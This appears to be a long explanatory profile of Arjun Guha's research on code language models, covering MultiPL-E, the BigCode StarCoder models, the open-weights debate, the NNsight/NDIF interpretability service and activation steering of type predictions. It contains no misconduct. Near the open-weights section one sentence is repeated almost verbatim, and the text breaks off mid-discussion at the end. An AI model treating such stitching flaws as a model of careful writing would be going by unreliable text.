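# Arjun Guha on open interpretability infrastructure and the inner workings of code language models

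## From programming languages research to open code models

Arjun Guha is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston who studies programming languages and the large language models that write code. The university's Khoury College of Computer Sciences lists him as an associate professor, and according to his home page he is also the college's area chair for software. He received his PhD from Brown University in 2012, was a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst before moving to Northeastern.

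His early work developed precise foundations for languages that had been created without them. His Brown dissertation covered type-checking for JavaScript and the language's semantics, a mathematical account of what each construct does. Several other researchers built on it, according to an older speaker biography, ONUG's *Arjun Guha*. At Cornell he used Coq, a tool that checks mathematical proofs, to model software-defined networks, in which programs control how traffic moves. His first talk at the trading firm Jane Street, in 2017, was about verifying the languages that administrators use to configure computer systems. He has also worked on gradually typed languages, such as TypeScript or annotated Python, which let programmers mix typed and untyped code.

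Guha returned to Jane Street in 2025 to give a talk on code LLMs, which are large language models trained largely on source code or used to write it. In the talk, *How Language Models Model Programming Languages and How Programmers Model Language Models*, he divided his research into three strands: making models better at low-resource programming languages, such as OCaml and Racket, which have little available training data; studying how people use the models; and studying how the models work internally while they program. Code helps with all three because researchers can run a program, type-check it, or rename its variables without changing what it does, none of which is possible with English prose. Guha thinks this makes programming a very good setting for studying model internals, though most such research is in other domains. He is also a co-principal investigator of the National Deep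 Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service for experiments on model internals.

### How a code model turns a prompt into a program

Before a prompt reaches a language model, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an integer. Qwen 2.5 Coder, the small 3-billion-parameter model Guha used in his talk, has roughly 150,000 possible tokens. Its embedding layer turns each integer into a vector of about 2,000 numbers. Thirty-six more layers refine those vectors one after another, and a last step converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for OCaml, "let" should be more likely than "def", since OCaml programs tend to start with "let" and Python functions with "def". The software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

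Any vector that a layer computes along the way is an activation. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. Simplifying a little, if $x_l$ is that vector after layer $l$, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_{l+1}(x_l, \text{context})$$

where $f_{l+1}$ is the next layer's contribution and "context" stands for the vectors of the earlier tokens. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, information that one layer writes can still be there many layers later. A researcher can read the vector at any point, or change it in mid-run and see what happens to the output.

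Doing that requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers learned during training. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and then run, inspect and alter the model. The company behind a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, and customers send prompts and receive text through a programming interface (an API).

Code LLMs are usually scored by pass@1, the expected share of problems that the model solves with a single generated program, judged by running tests. Models pick tokens partly at random, so one try per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore generate many programs for each problem, often 200, compute the fraction that pass every test, and average those fractions over all problems.

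### MultiPL-E: one test in nineteen languages

In the summer of 2022, GitHub Copilot was on the market but ChatGPT had not yet been released. The main benchmarks laboratories used for code were HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems from OpenAI, and MBPP, a somewhat easier set of about 400 from Google. In each problem, the model receives a function's signature and a description and has to write the body. Both benchmarks were entirely in Python, so developers were training models on many programming languages but testing them almost exclusively on Python.

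*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022), which Guha co-authored, translated both benchmarks into 18 more languages. Writing a full translator from Python to a language such as Perl is a large project, but the team did not need one because the model being tested writes the solution. They only had to translate the signature, the descriptive comment, the tests, and type annotations where the target language needs them. Tests in these benchmarks only compare simple values such as numbers, strings and lists, so a compiler for them can be tiny. The Racket compiler is 38 lines long, and the longest, for Swift, is 479.

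Problem 95 of HumanEval shows what such a compiler does. The function must return true if a dictionary's keys are all lower-case strings or all upper-case strings, and false otherwise, including when the dictionary is empty.

| Part of the problem | Python | Perl |
|---|---|---|
| Data structure in the description | dictionary | hash |
| Value for "yes" | True | 1 |
| Value for "no" | False | the empty string |
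| Arguments | named in the signature | a line that takes them off a special array and names them |

When the team left the naming line, shown in the last row, out of the Perl prompts, the pass@1 of OpenAI's Codex model fell by 8 percentage points. Small details like this are why the project needed people who knew each language. In an interview for Podcast Addict's *Timing's not Everything* (2025), Guha recalled that it took students who were all interested in "their own weird programming languages".

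Codex was the strongest of the three models in the 2022 results. It solved 45.9% of HumanEval in Python and slightly more in JavaScript, though the difference was within the noise. It also scored above 40% in C++, Java, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust, Scala and Lua. It scored lower in the other nine languages, with D, R and Racket among the weakest. Popularity explained much of the pattern but not all of it. Lua, for example, ranked ninth despite accounting for only about 0.2% of GitHub activity. Codex often answered Racket problems with Markdown, and Cassano and colleagues suspect this is because Racket files open with the line "#lang racket", which looks like a Markdown heading.

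They also found no measurable difference in Codex's performance between statically and dynamically typed languages. But when they replaced every type in the TypeScript signatures with the catch-all "any", pass@1 dropped by 2.5 points, so the model was making some use of the type information in the prompt.

OpenAI had not published Codex's training data, so the model might have trained on HumanEval's Python solutions, which would make these numbers less trustworthy. Cassano and colleagues respond that the translated problems were new, and that Codex did as well on some of them as on the originals. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, since a model that had memorised a Python solution might be able to translate it into another language. They also acknowledge that the problems are a mix of basic exercises and easy interview questions, and that people rarely use Rust and Bash for the same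 jobs.

By 2025, the best models scored at or near 90% on MultiPL-E, according to figures Guha showed from the paper on Kimi K2, a very large open model. Others had found that about 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, so he called it saturated, meaning that models have almost no room left to improve on it. His group has since built a successor, Agnostics, and other teams have moved to larger tasks. *PolyCodeEval* (2026), which cites MultiPL-E, covers tasks from single functions to whole repositories.

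### BigCode: SantaCoder, StarCoder and StarCoder2

Researchers could use MultiPL-E to measure closed models, but not to explain their scores. The BigCode project, which began the same autumn, offered open models whose training data was also open. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) traces the project to a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of the software company ServiceNow and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The two companies announced BigCode in September 2022, supplied the computing power and invited researchers to join. By May 2023 it had 675 participants. The original technical goal was a 12-billion-parameter model to match Codex.

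Guha led BigCode's working group on evaluation, he said in Northeastern University's 2023 article *Responsible AI model for programmers being advanced by Northeastern computer scientist*, and his group ran most of the tests on Northeastern's computing cluster. MultiPL-E, which Guha co-authored, became one of the project's main benchmarks. The testing took place inside the project that built the models and was not an outside audit, but anyone could repeat it because BigCode published the models, the data and the testing code.

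The team first assembled The Stack, a collection of source code from GitHub under permissive licences, which let others reuse code with few conditions. The version used for StarCoder holds 6.4 terabytes, filtered from 102. According to an appendix to *The Stack* (2022), the first release mistakenly counted some "weak copyleft" licences, which attach conditions to modified code, as permissive. The team removed those files, which made up less than 0.5% of the Python portion.

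Developers could look up whether their code was in The Stack and ask BigCode to remove it. Nine people had asked by the end of October 2022, and 44 by the time the team prepared StarCoder's data. These numbers are tiny for a dataset of this size, but they are weak evidence of consent because developers have to know the dataset exists before they can opt out. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) report in *StarCoder* that they held interviews and workshops with 50 people, and that none of the interviewees wanted to opt out. But they found these people through the Alan Turing Institute and open-data events, where sympathy for such a project is likely. Some of the people who did opt out wrote that BigCode should have asked permission first, or that using their code without payment was unfair. Opting out also works one repository at a time, so copies of the code in other people's repositories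 stay in the dataset.

SantaCoder, the first model, came out in December 2022 with 1.1 billion parameters and covered Java, JavaScript and Python. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *SantaCoder* that it generally matched or beat open models several times its size. Given 100 tries per problem, it solved 49% of HumanEval in Python, against 47% for Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter InCoder. The more useful finding was that scores fell in all three languages when BigCode trained only on files from repositories with at least five GitHub stars, the site's popularity votes. Other teams had used stars as a sign of good code. The gap in scores opened early in training, so the smaller amount of data was probably not the only reason for it.

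StarCoder followed in May 2023. The team trained StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens from more than 80 languages, then trained it on another 35 billion tokens of Python to make StarCoder. The table compares pass@1 scores on the translated HumanEval with those of code-cushman-001, an OpenAI model that had powered the first version of Copilot.

| Language | code-cushman-001 | StarCoderBase | StarCoder |
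|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.7% | 30.4% | 33.6% |
| JavaScript | 31.3% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| TypeScript | 31.3% | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| R | 11.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
| Julia | 1.5% | 21.1% | 23.0% |
| Ruby | 28.6% | 17.3% | 1.2% |
| Racket | 7.1% | 11.8% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that StarCoder matches or outperforms code-cushman-001 and stays competitive in most languages after the extra Python training. That is fair, but it omits that scores in Ruby and Racket fell sharply and that code-cushman-001 was not OpenAI's best model. The larger Codex model in the MultiPL-E study had already reached 45.9% in Python. Li and colleagues also tracked scores during training and found that, late on, performance improved only for languages with about a gigabyte of data or more. This is discouraging for a researcher who hopes to improve results in OCaml and Racket simply by training for longer.

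For *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), ServiceNow, Hugging Face and NVIDIA trained three more models, and Guha again took part. The new dataset drew mainly on Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. It contains about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 languages, by the count in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey that describes The Stack v2 as the current industry standard. (The survey credits the second version with introducing the opt-out, which in fact dates from 2022.)

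These models are now outdated as tools for writing code. StarCoder solved about a third of a set of problems on which the best models approached 90% two years later. The data has stayed useful for longer, and so has StarCoder as a research subject. Guha and Francesca Lucchetti later used StarCoder models to study wrong type predictions.

### The argument over open weights

Guha's case for openness begins with evaluation. He told Northeastern University in 2023 that a company can spend an enormous amount on a model and still not know whether it is any good. The few firms that can afford to build the largest models do not share what the technology can do, he said, and when asked, their "disingenuous" answer will always be "anything". An academic can test a model rigorously and report its strengths and weaknesses, including the uses that need "serious guardrails". The article's reporter adds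 that outsiders know little about how companies develop these models and so cannot meaningfully help shape them.

In that interview, he worried about using the models to make decisions about other people, such as those on loan applications or job openings. He wanted more discussion of when the models do more harm than good. He was also working with two companies, MathWorks and Roblox, on adapting StarCoder, and his home page lists gifts from Google and Meta among his funding.

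Part of this case does not strictly need open weights. MultiPL-E tested Codex through OpenAI's public API and mapped its strengths and weaknesses well enough. The API could not show whether Codex had trained on the test, but checking that requires the training data, which many open-weight developers also withhold. Companies can also withdraw an API model, which makes old results hard to reproduce. OpenAI had deprecated code-cushman-001 by the time BigCode compared StarCoder with it. Li and colleagues note that API access limits research on safety and on models' inner workings, since a service that returns only text gives no access to activations. This is probably the best argument for open weights in Guha's own field, because interpretability research requires access to the internals.

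The same paper states the main objections to releasing weights. Wider access raises the likelihood of misuse, and while a company can shut down an API, released weights are "nearly impossible" to retract. Another objection concerns accountability. The company that hosts a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off users, and anyone harmed knows whom to blame. With open weights, one group trains the model, another modifies it, and a third builds a product on it, so each can blame the others.

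Li and colleagues reply that closed development has dangers too. It concentrates power in rich organisations, leaves a small team to foresee consequences they may not fully understand, and keeps outside experts from auditing the result. I think most people on either side would grant that these points are true, but they do not show that misuse of open models is rare or mild.

These are real drawbacks, but they do not show that misuse of open models is rare or mild. A more direct reply is to consider what a given release adds. StarCoder solved a third of a set of simple puzzles and roughly matched a model that OpenAI had already offered, so a would-be malware author gained little from it. That reply gets weaker as open models improve, and they have improved a great deal. It also doesn't address the problem that developers who judge a release harmless cannot take it back if someone later makes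 the model more capable.

BigCode tried to limit misuse through StarCoder's OpenRAIL-M licence, which lets anyone use and redistribute the model without a fee but forbids certain uses, such as generating malware. The restrictions carry over to modified versions and to applications. Li and colleagues call them enforceable, which may be true in court, but in practice a licence works on people who mind breaking it, such as a company with lawyers. BigCode cannot see what a criminal does with the model on a private machine, and the terms do not technically prevent anything. The licence does help somewhat with accountability, because it gives each later user written duties. BigCode also withheld some material, a control that does not depend on users' good behaviour. Its members removed 654 files that a scanner had flagged as unsafe, and its legal and ethics group declined to release a dataset of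 known malicious code, even though security researchers might have found it useful.

Open weights are also of little use to a researcher who cannot run the model. Guha's group could test StarCoder on a university cluster, but he pointed out in 2025 that a model such as the 400-billion-parameter Llama is very expensive to host.

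## NNsight and NDIF: shared access to the insides of large models

Commercial APIs hide a model's internals, and most university groups cannot afford to run the largest open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit on model size at about 70 billion parameters, even for a lab with high-end graphics processors (GPUs). A 530-billion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, so researchers have to split it across several machines and adapt their experiment's code to that setup.

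The paper has 20 authors, including Guha and Lucchetti. It describes NNsight, a free Python library for writing experiments on model internals, and NDIF, a service that runs those experiments on large models it already has loaded. Lucchetti and Guha used NNsight for their steering experiments on code LLMs.

### Which models researchers were studying

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted to see how far research in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, lagged behind the available models. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field and kept the 184 that ran experiments on standard open-weight language models. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, on which guessing earns about 25%.

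Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available. In 2019–2020, the median open model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures describe the field as of 2024 and are good evidence that few groups studied large models, but weaker evidence about why. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say only that engineering barriers "may" be part of the explanation. Small models are also quicker to experiment on, and researchers who can answer a question with one have little reason to rent a cluster.

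### From code to an intervention graph

Most open models run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. Researchers usually intervene on one by writing a hook, a function that PyTorch calls when the model reaches a certain layer. This works well on one machine, but with a very large model, the code for the experiment gets mixed with the code that distributes the model across GPUs. NNsight separates the two by turning the experiment into its own object, the intervention graph, which a researcher can save to a file or send to whoever is running the model.

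The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch inside a block called a tracing context. This is a lightly adapted version of the paper's example, which uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta:

```python
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

Here `mlp` stands for a component of layer 16 that receives the activations of thousands of neurons. The second line sets three of those activations to 10 at the prompt's last token, and the third saves the model's output. With this change the model gives the opposite answer, for example "lie" instead of "truth". The example is meant to show how short the code is, and one prompt is not enough to establish what those neurons normally do.

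In the version of NNsight that the paper describes, the code works as follows:

1. Nothing runs while Python goes through the block. The model's internal values are placeholders, called proxies, and every operation on a proxy adds a node to the graph.
2. At the end of the block the graph is complete. NNsight can check for some mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong size, without running the model.
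3. With `remote=True`, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. Without it, the graph runs on the researcher's own machine.
4. The machine that holds the model runs it and carries out the graph's operations at the right layers.
5. Each value disappears once no later step needs it, unless the researcher marked it with `.save()`. Saved values go back to the researcher.

In this approach, called deferred execution, the code first describes the experiment and the computation happens afterwards. For a remote run, the researcher's computer needs only an outline of the model with the sizes of its parts, so a laptop is enough.

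A model's own computation is also a graph, $C = (V, A, E)$, where $V$ contains values, $A$ contains operations, and $E$ contains the arrows between them. An edit adds a second, usually tiny graph $C' = (V', A', E')$. Getters and setters connect the two:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

A getter carries a value from the model to an operation in the edit, and a setter carries a value from the edit back to an operation in the model. In the example, a getter fetches the neurons' activations and a setter returns the altered version. Saving the output requires only a getter.

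The combined graph must not contain a loop, because no value can depend on itself. So for a getter $(v, a')$ and a setter $(v', a)$ in the same edit, there must be no path from $a$ to $v$ or from $v'$ to $a'$. A researcher can therefore copy a vector from layer 5 into layer 20 in a single run, but copying one from layer 20 into layer 5 takes two runs, because the vector at layer 20 already depends on layer 5. The first run saves the vector and the second inserts it.

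### Sharing one loaded model

NDIF keeps one copy of a model loaded and lets many people send graphs to it. Each graph changes a single run, and NNsight removes the changes afterwards so the next user gets the original model. Users can directly access only a copy of the shared parameters. The model's developer still controls who has permission to use it, because NNsight has to download the model's outline from Hugging Face, which refuses users the developer has not approved.

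The 2024 version of NDIF queued requests and ran the model separately for each one. When the team simulated up to 100 simultaneous users, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. Sharing therefore saved memory, because 100 users needed only one copy of the model, but it did not save computation. The team planned to combine several users' requests in one run but had not done so.

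Anthropic had built a similar system, Garçon, for its own staff by 2021. Garçon lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes sharing a model unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy, which is expensive. Petals, an open-source system, spreads a model's layers across volunteers' machines. Its users run their interventions on their own computers, which is safe for everyone else, but the activations have to be sent to the user's computer and back during a run.

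### Speed

For their speed tests, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. In one of their examples, they give the model the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of" and replace the layer-5 vector at the end of "Louvre" with the matching vector from a prompt about the Colosseum. The model then answers "Rome" instead of "Paris".

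On a researcher's own hardware, NNsight was about as fast as TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit. All four libraries patched a batch of 32 examples on Llama-3.1-8B in about a third of a second. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 4.5 to 6 seconds for the others, probably because it converts the parameters to a standard format. The authors sensibly conclude that people should choose among these libraries by features and ease of use.

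They then compared a local machine with NDIF on OPT, a family of open models in many sizes. Times are in seconds.

| Parameters | Loading, local | Loading, NDIF | Patching, local | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 30 billion | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| 66 billion | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

The NNsight and NDIF paper reports that NDIF is faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. This holds for loading and patching together, but patching alone was slower on NDIF at every size. The whole gain comes from not having to load the model, which a local user does once per session. With the 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF saves about 23 seconds at the start and loses 0.85 seconds on every batch, so the local machine catches up after about 27 batches. A researcher who already has suitable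 GPUs would be better off using them for a long experiment. NDIF matters most to people who could not load the model themselves, and the timings don't measure that benefit.

NDIF was about as fast as Petals when the model simply processed text. It was much faster when the experiment involved patching, because it makes the change on the server and can send back just the final measurement. The team ran both systems privately on a one-GPU server, with a connection of about 60 megabytes a second, so the result does not cover Petals as volunteers run it.

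### The grant and the people

The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF. In 2024 it announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for a platform that would show researchers the internal computations of large models. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern, is the principal investigator. The co-principal investigators are Guha, Jonathan Bell, Carla Brodley and Byron Wallace. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois provides the computers, and Northeastern writes the software. The grant also pays for training, which NDIF runs with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges.

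In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, Guha said that large models need specialised hardware that most labs cannot afford, and that experiments on their internals require running them very differently from how a commercial service does. "The infrastructure for conducting science on large-scale AI does not exist today," he added. Anthropic's staff had Garçon, but no one else could use it.

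### What has changed since the paper

NDIF began testing its largest model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with a pilot group of researchers at the end of 2024. In June 2025 it pre-released NNsight 0.5, which dropped the proxies central to the paper's design.

NDIF's *nnsight*, the guide to version 0.6.2, describes the replacement. NNsight captures the source code in the tracing block and runs it in a separate thread, alongside the model. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer, then receives the actual numbers. Researchers can therefore use ordinary Python on real values, whereas the old design could only record operations that NNsight could turn into nodes. But the code must access layers in the order the model runs them. Accessing layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because the model has already passed layer 2.

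The change also weakens part of the paper's argument for safe sharing, in which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrasted NNsight's graphs with the arbitrary code that Garçon allows. NNsight 0.5 was meant to let people run any code inside the tracing block, so the form of a request no longer limits what it can do. Safety now depends on how well NDIF's servers restrict and isolate the code they receive.

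According to NDIF's *Releases* (2026), NNsight has had rebuilt support for vLLM, a popular system for running language models quickly, since December 2025. This includes support for running on several GPUs at once. The 2024 paper had listed vLLM among the systems that gave no access to internals. The current version, 0.8.4, came out in November 2026, and NDIF's *nnsight* page for it still uses the tracing block, `.save()` and `remote=True`. People who don't program can run experiments through Workbench, a website that NDIF opened for public testing in October 2025.

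By mid-2026 NDIF was running on one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40s each, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. That page lists the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot" and two larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, as "warm". Hot models are presumably kept loaded, while NDIF loads warm ones on request. Memory probably explains the difference. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, and Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 at the usual 16-bit precision, which leaves too little room for DeepSeek-R1. The near-instant loading in the 2024 tests therefore applies to hot models, and users of the largest models may have to wait.

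NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, a respectable number for a young project. But NNsight also runs on people's own machines, so it is unclear how many of those studies needed the shared service. The featured models are also getting old. Llama 3.1 was released in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Users can ask NDIF to load others, but a service with 32 GPUs will struggle to keep up if the best open models continue to grow.

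### How democratic is it?

The paper's subtitle describes the work as democratising access to the internals of open-weight models. Within those limits, the claim is fairly accurate. NDIF's *Get Started* page offers a free key, and a researcher with a laptop can now run experiments on a model that would otherwise require many expensive GPUs.

But the service depends on public money, which affects who can use it. Anyone can install NNsight, while NDIF's *The Fabric* reserves the NSF-funded computers for research and teaching by people with a US affiliation or collaborator. The server software is also open, so another country or university could set up its own NDIF, but it would still have to buy the GPUs, which were the original obstacle. If the funding ended, the software would remain available, but most of the people the project was meant to help would lose their access to large models.

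Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their tools still do not give outside researchers access to closed models, but say that companies could adopt the same interface themselves. NNsight's users do not need a copy of the weights, so a company could, in principle, let outsiders study a model's activations while keeping its weights secret.

Bau makes a longer case for this in a memo he wrote alone, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024). He presents structured access, in which outsiders can inspect and modify a model that stays on someone else's servers, as a middle way between open and closed models. His objections to both are much the same as those in the StarCoder paper, but he adds the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose released weights nobody could recall when people used it to make child sexual abuse material. With structured access,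 a host could update a model or add safeguards as soon as someone found a problem. Companies that did not trust each other could use a neutral host.

Bau expects companies to worry about theft, and proposes limiting how much data can leave the servers so that copying a model's weights would take months or years. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so stretching the theft over a year would mean limiting all users combined to about 63 kilobytes a second. That is roughly two residual-stream vectors a second from a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B. Bau answers that researchers can do their analysis on the server and download only the results. NNsight supports this, even for training small models on activations, but the limit would rule out downloading activations in bulk.

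The proposal is technically plausible. The bigger difficulty is that companies have little reason to accept it. Bau argues that they would gain from a more productive community of outside developers, but they would also have to build and secure a new service and would expose details that competitors would like to see. *The Fabric* still describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black boxes.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that access to internals could also help people exploit a model's weaknesses. They respond by urging responsible use and monitoring, which is a weak safeguard. The added risk is probably small for the models NDIF hosts today, because attackers can already download them and work in private, whereas NDIF can cut off a user. The risk would be greater if companies adopted the proposal for closed models, because attackers would gain access to internals they cannot see now.

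## Why code models predict the wrong types

Guha's own group used NNsight and NDIF to study type prediction, the task of filling in a missing type annotation so that the program still passes the type checker. An annotation states what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or a string. In this Python function, the model has to fill in the blank:

```python
def is_palindrome(s: ____):
    s = s.lower()
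    return s[::-1] == s
```

The answer is `str`, Python's name for a string, since the body converts `s` to lower case and compares it with its reverse.

Type prediction differs from the type inference that OCaml and Haskell compilers perform. In those languages, every variable has a type even if the programmer never writes it down, and a standard algorithm can usually work out the most general one. In gradually typed languages, there is often no single correct type. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (Yee and Guha, 2023) gives the example of a JavaScript function that returns `x + x`, which adds numbers but joins strings. If a program calls it with both, the only annotation that works for `x` is the catch-all `any`, which gives a reader no information. The hard part of type prediction is finding a type that is precise but still consistent with the rest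 of the program. Good predictions would save a lot of work. Airbnb's engineers took more than two years to annotate 6 million lines of JavaScript.

### Running the type checker

Researchers had usually scored these models by accuracy, the share of predictions that exactly match what a programmer wrote. Yee and Guha argue that this is misleading. Accuracy can't be measured on code that nobody has annotated, and it counts `string | number` as wrong if the programmer wrote the equivalent `number | string`. It also doesn't measure how much damage a few mistakes do, because one bad annotation can stop a whole package from type-checking.

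They built a tool, TypeWeaver, that inserts a model's predicted types into JavaScript code and runs the TypeScript compiler on the result. They tried it on 513 widely used packages with three models: DeepTyper and LambdaNet, two older neural networks built to predict types, and InCoder, Meta's general code LLM.

| | DeepTyper | LambdaNet | InCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that match human annotations | 32.1% | 41.5% | 27.3% |
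| Packages that type-check | 20.7% | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Files without errors | 43.4% | 25.2% | 69.2% |
| Trivial annotations, such as `any`, in error-free files | about 60% | about 25% | about 40% |

LambdaNet was the most accurate model and the worst at producing code that type-checks, which supports Yee and Guha's argument. But it used the fewest trivial annotations, so part of its poor result comes from predicting more informative types.

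InCoder's 69.2% somewhat overstates how well it did. Yee and Guha had it annotate only function parameters, while the other two models also annotated variables and return values, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. InCoder's figure was 56.1% before the packages were converted to a newer module format, and most of the rise came from a single package with over 400 files.

Passing the type checker doesn't prove that a type is right, either. LambdaNet labelled one parameter a string in code that throws an error unless the parameter is a function. The compiler accepted the annotation, although anyone who followed it and passed a string would always get the error. Yee and Guha acknowledge such limits and present their test as a better measure than accuracy, but not a definitive one.

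### Edits that fool a model

TypeWeaver measured how often models fail but could not explain why. One suspicion was that models rely on names, for example by predicting that any variable called `n` is an integer, regardless of how the program uses it. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, looked for the cause inside five open-weight models.

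They started with real Python and TypeScript programs and kept the annotations that each model predicted correctly. Then they made random edits that left the program's behaviour unchanged, asked the model again after each edit, and stopped at the first wrong answer. Their example program defines a class, `Point`, that stores two coordinates without annotations. A function then moves a point along one axis, and the model has to fill in the blank with `float`:

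```python
def delta_x(p: Point, x: ____):
    p.x = p.x + x
```

| Edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Rename a type | `Point` becomes `Type0` everywhere |
| Rename a variable | The argument `x` of `delta_x` becomes `tmp`, in the signature and the body |
| Delete another annotation | `p: Point` becomes `p` |

They could also rename a built-in type. In one real 70-line program, changing the argument name `config` to `__tmp0` made a model switch from the correct answer, `dict`, to `Repository`, a type it had made up.

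A prediction counts as wrong if it differs from the type the programmer wrote, a standard Yee and Guha had criticised. Nothing in the `Point` program rules out `int`, for example, so a model could give an answer that type-checks and still be marked wrong. Names are legitimate evidence in such cases, because they help a reader guess which of several possible types the programmer intended.

### Steering the model back

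Lucchetti and Guha argue that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, but that it fails to activate on the edited programs. Their evidence comes from activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour without retraining it. The other explanation they considered was that the models had learned only textual shortcuts, which break when the text looks unfamiliar.

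To build the vector, they ran the model on hundreds of pairs of prompts. Each pair has an original program $p^+$, on which the model predicts the right type $t$, and an edited version $p^-$, on which it does not. They recorded the residual stream at the last token before the missing type and averaged the differences:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p^+,\,p^-,\,t)\in D}\bigl(A_\ell(p^+) - A_\ell(p^-)\bigr)$$

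Here $D$ is the set of pairs and $A_\ell(p)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $p$. Averaging should largely cancel out the details of individual programs, leaving whatever consistently separates successful prompts from failed ones. For a new edited program, the researchers added $v_\ell$ to $A_\ell(p)$ and let the model continue. They did this at five adjacent layers, each with its own vector, which worked better than steering one or three.

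Each test set had 100 tasks that the models had failed without steering, so the baseline accuracy was zero. No type was the answer to more than four tasks in a set. On TypeScript, steering in the later middle layers corrected 50–60% of the errors when the tasks combined all the kinds of edit, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. Results for Python were similar. The models were Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B, Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, and the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of StarCoderBase.

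Vectors computed from Python worked nearly as well on TypeScript as TypeScript's own, and vice versa. The computed vectors did much better than random ones. They also almost always beat a prompt containing two example tasks, though this comparison favours steering, since the vectors were computed from hundreds of pairs.

Steering mainly corrected real type errors, which Guha said in his 2025 talk was his goal, and did not make types more precise. Lucchetti and Guha compared 70 combinations of model, language and kind of edit, and found that steering did worse where more of the "wrong" answers already type-checked (r = −0.687). Most of those answers were vague, such as `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`. The correlation is between groups of tasks, so it cannot show what happened on each task, but the kinds of mistakes they found fit this interpretation.

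### What changed from the 2024 preprint

Lucchetti and Guha's 2024 preprint of the same title covered only the two StarCoderBase models and reported a higher best score, 90%, for the smaller model on Python programs with renamed types. It presented steering partly as a way to make models more robust, and in the one case they compared, they found it about as effective as fine-tuning (further training on the task). The 2025 version drops that comparison, concentrates on what steering reveals about the models, and adds the three other models, the test against prompting and the analysis of precision.

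The preprint lists exact scores for random vectors, and they make the results look more uneven. These are the shares of errors corrected in the 1-billion-parameter StarCoderBase:

| Edits | Python, steered | Python, random | TypeScript, steered | TypeScript, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 75% | 11% |
| Delete annotations | 48% | 20% | 41% | 31% |
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 29% | 26% |
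| All edits | 36% | 16% | 51% | 11% |

When a model starts with no correct answers, any change that reshuffles its answers can only raise its score, so the gap between the steered and random scores matters more than the steered score alone. That gap is large for renamed types. For renamed variables in TypeScript it is only 3 points, which could be chance. This is a problem because the original worry was that models rely on variable names. The larger StarCoderBase did better, with 26% against 9%, but steering still did not fix most of those errors.

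### Is there a robust mechanism?

The best argument for Lucchetti and Guha's conclusion is that the same fixed vector corrected tasks with many different types. A single vector cannot contain all those answers, so the right type must have come from the model's own processing of each program. This is good evidence that the models could still work out many of the types after the edits, and that a wrong answer alone does not show that a model lacks an ability.

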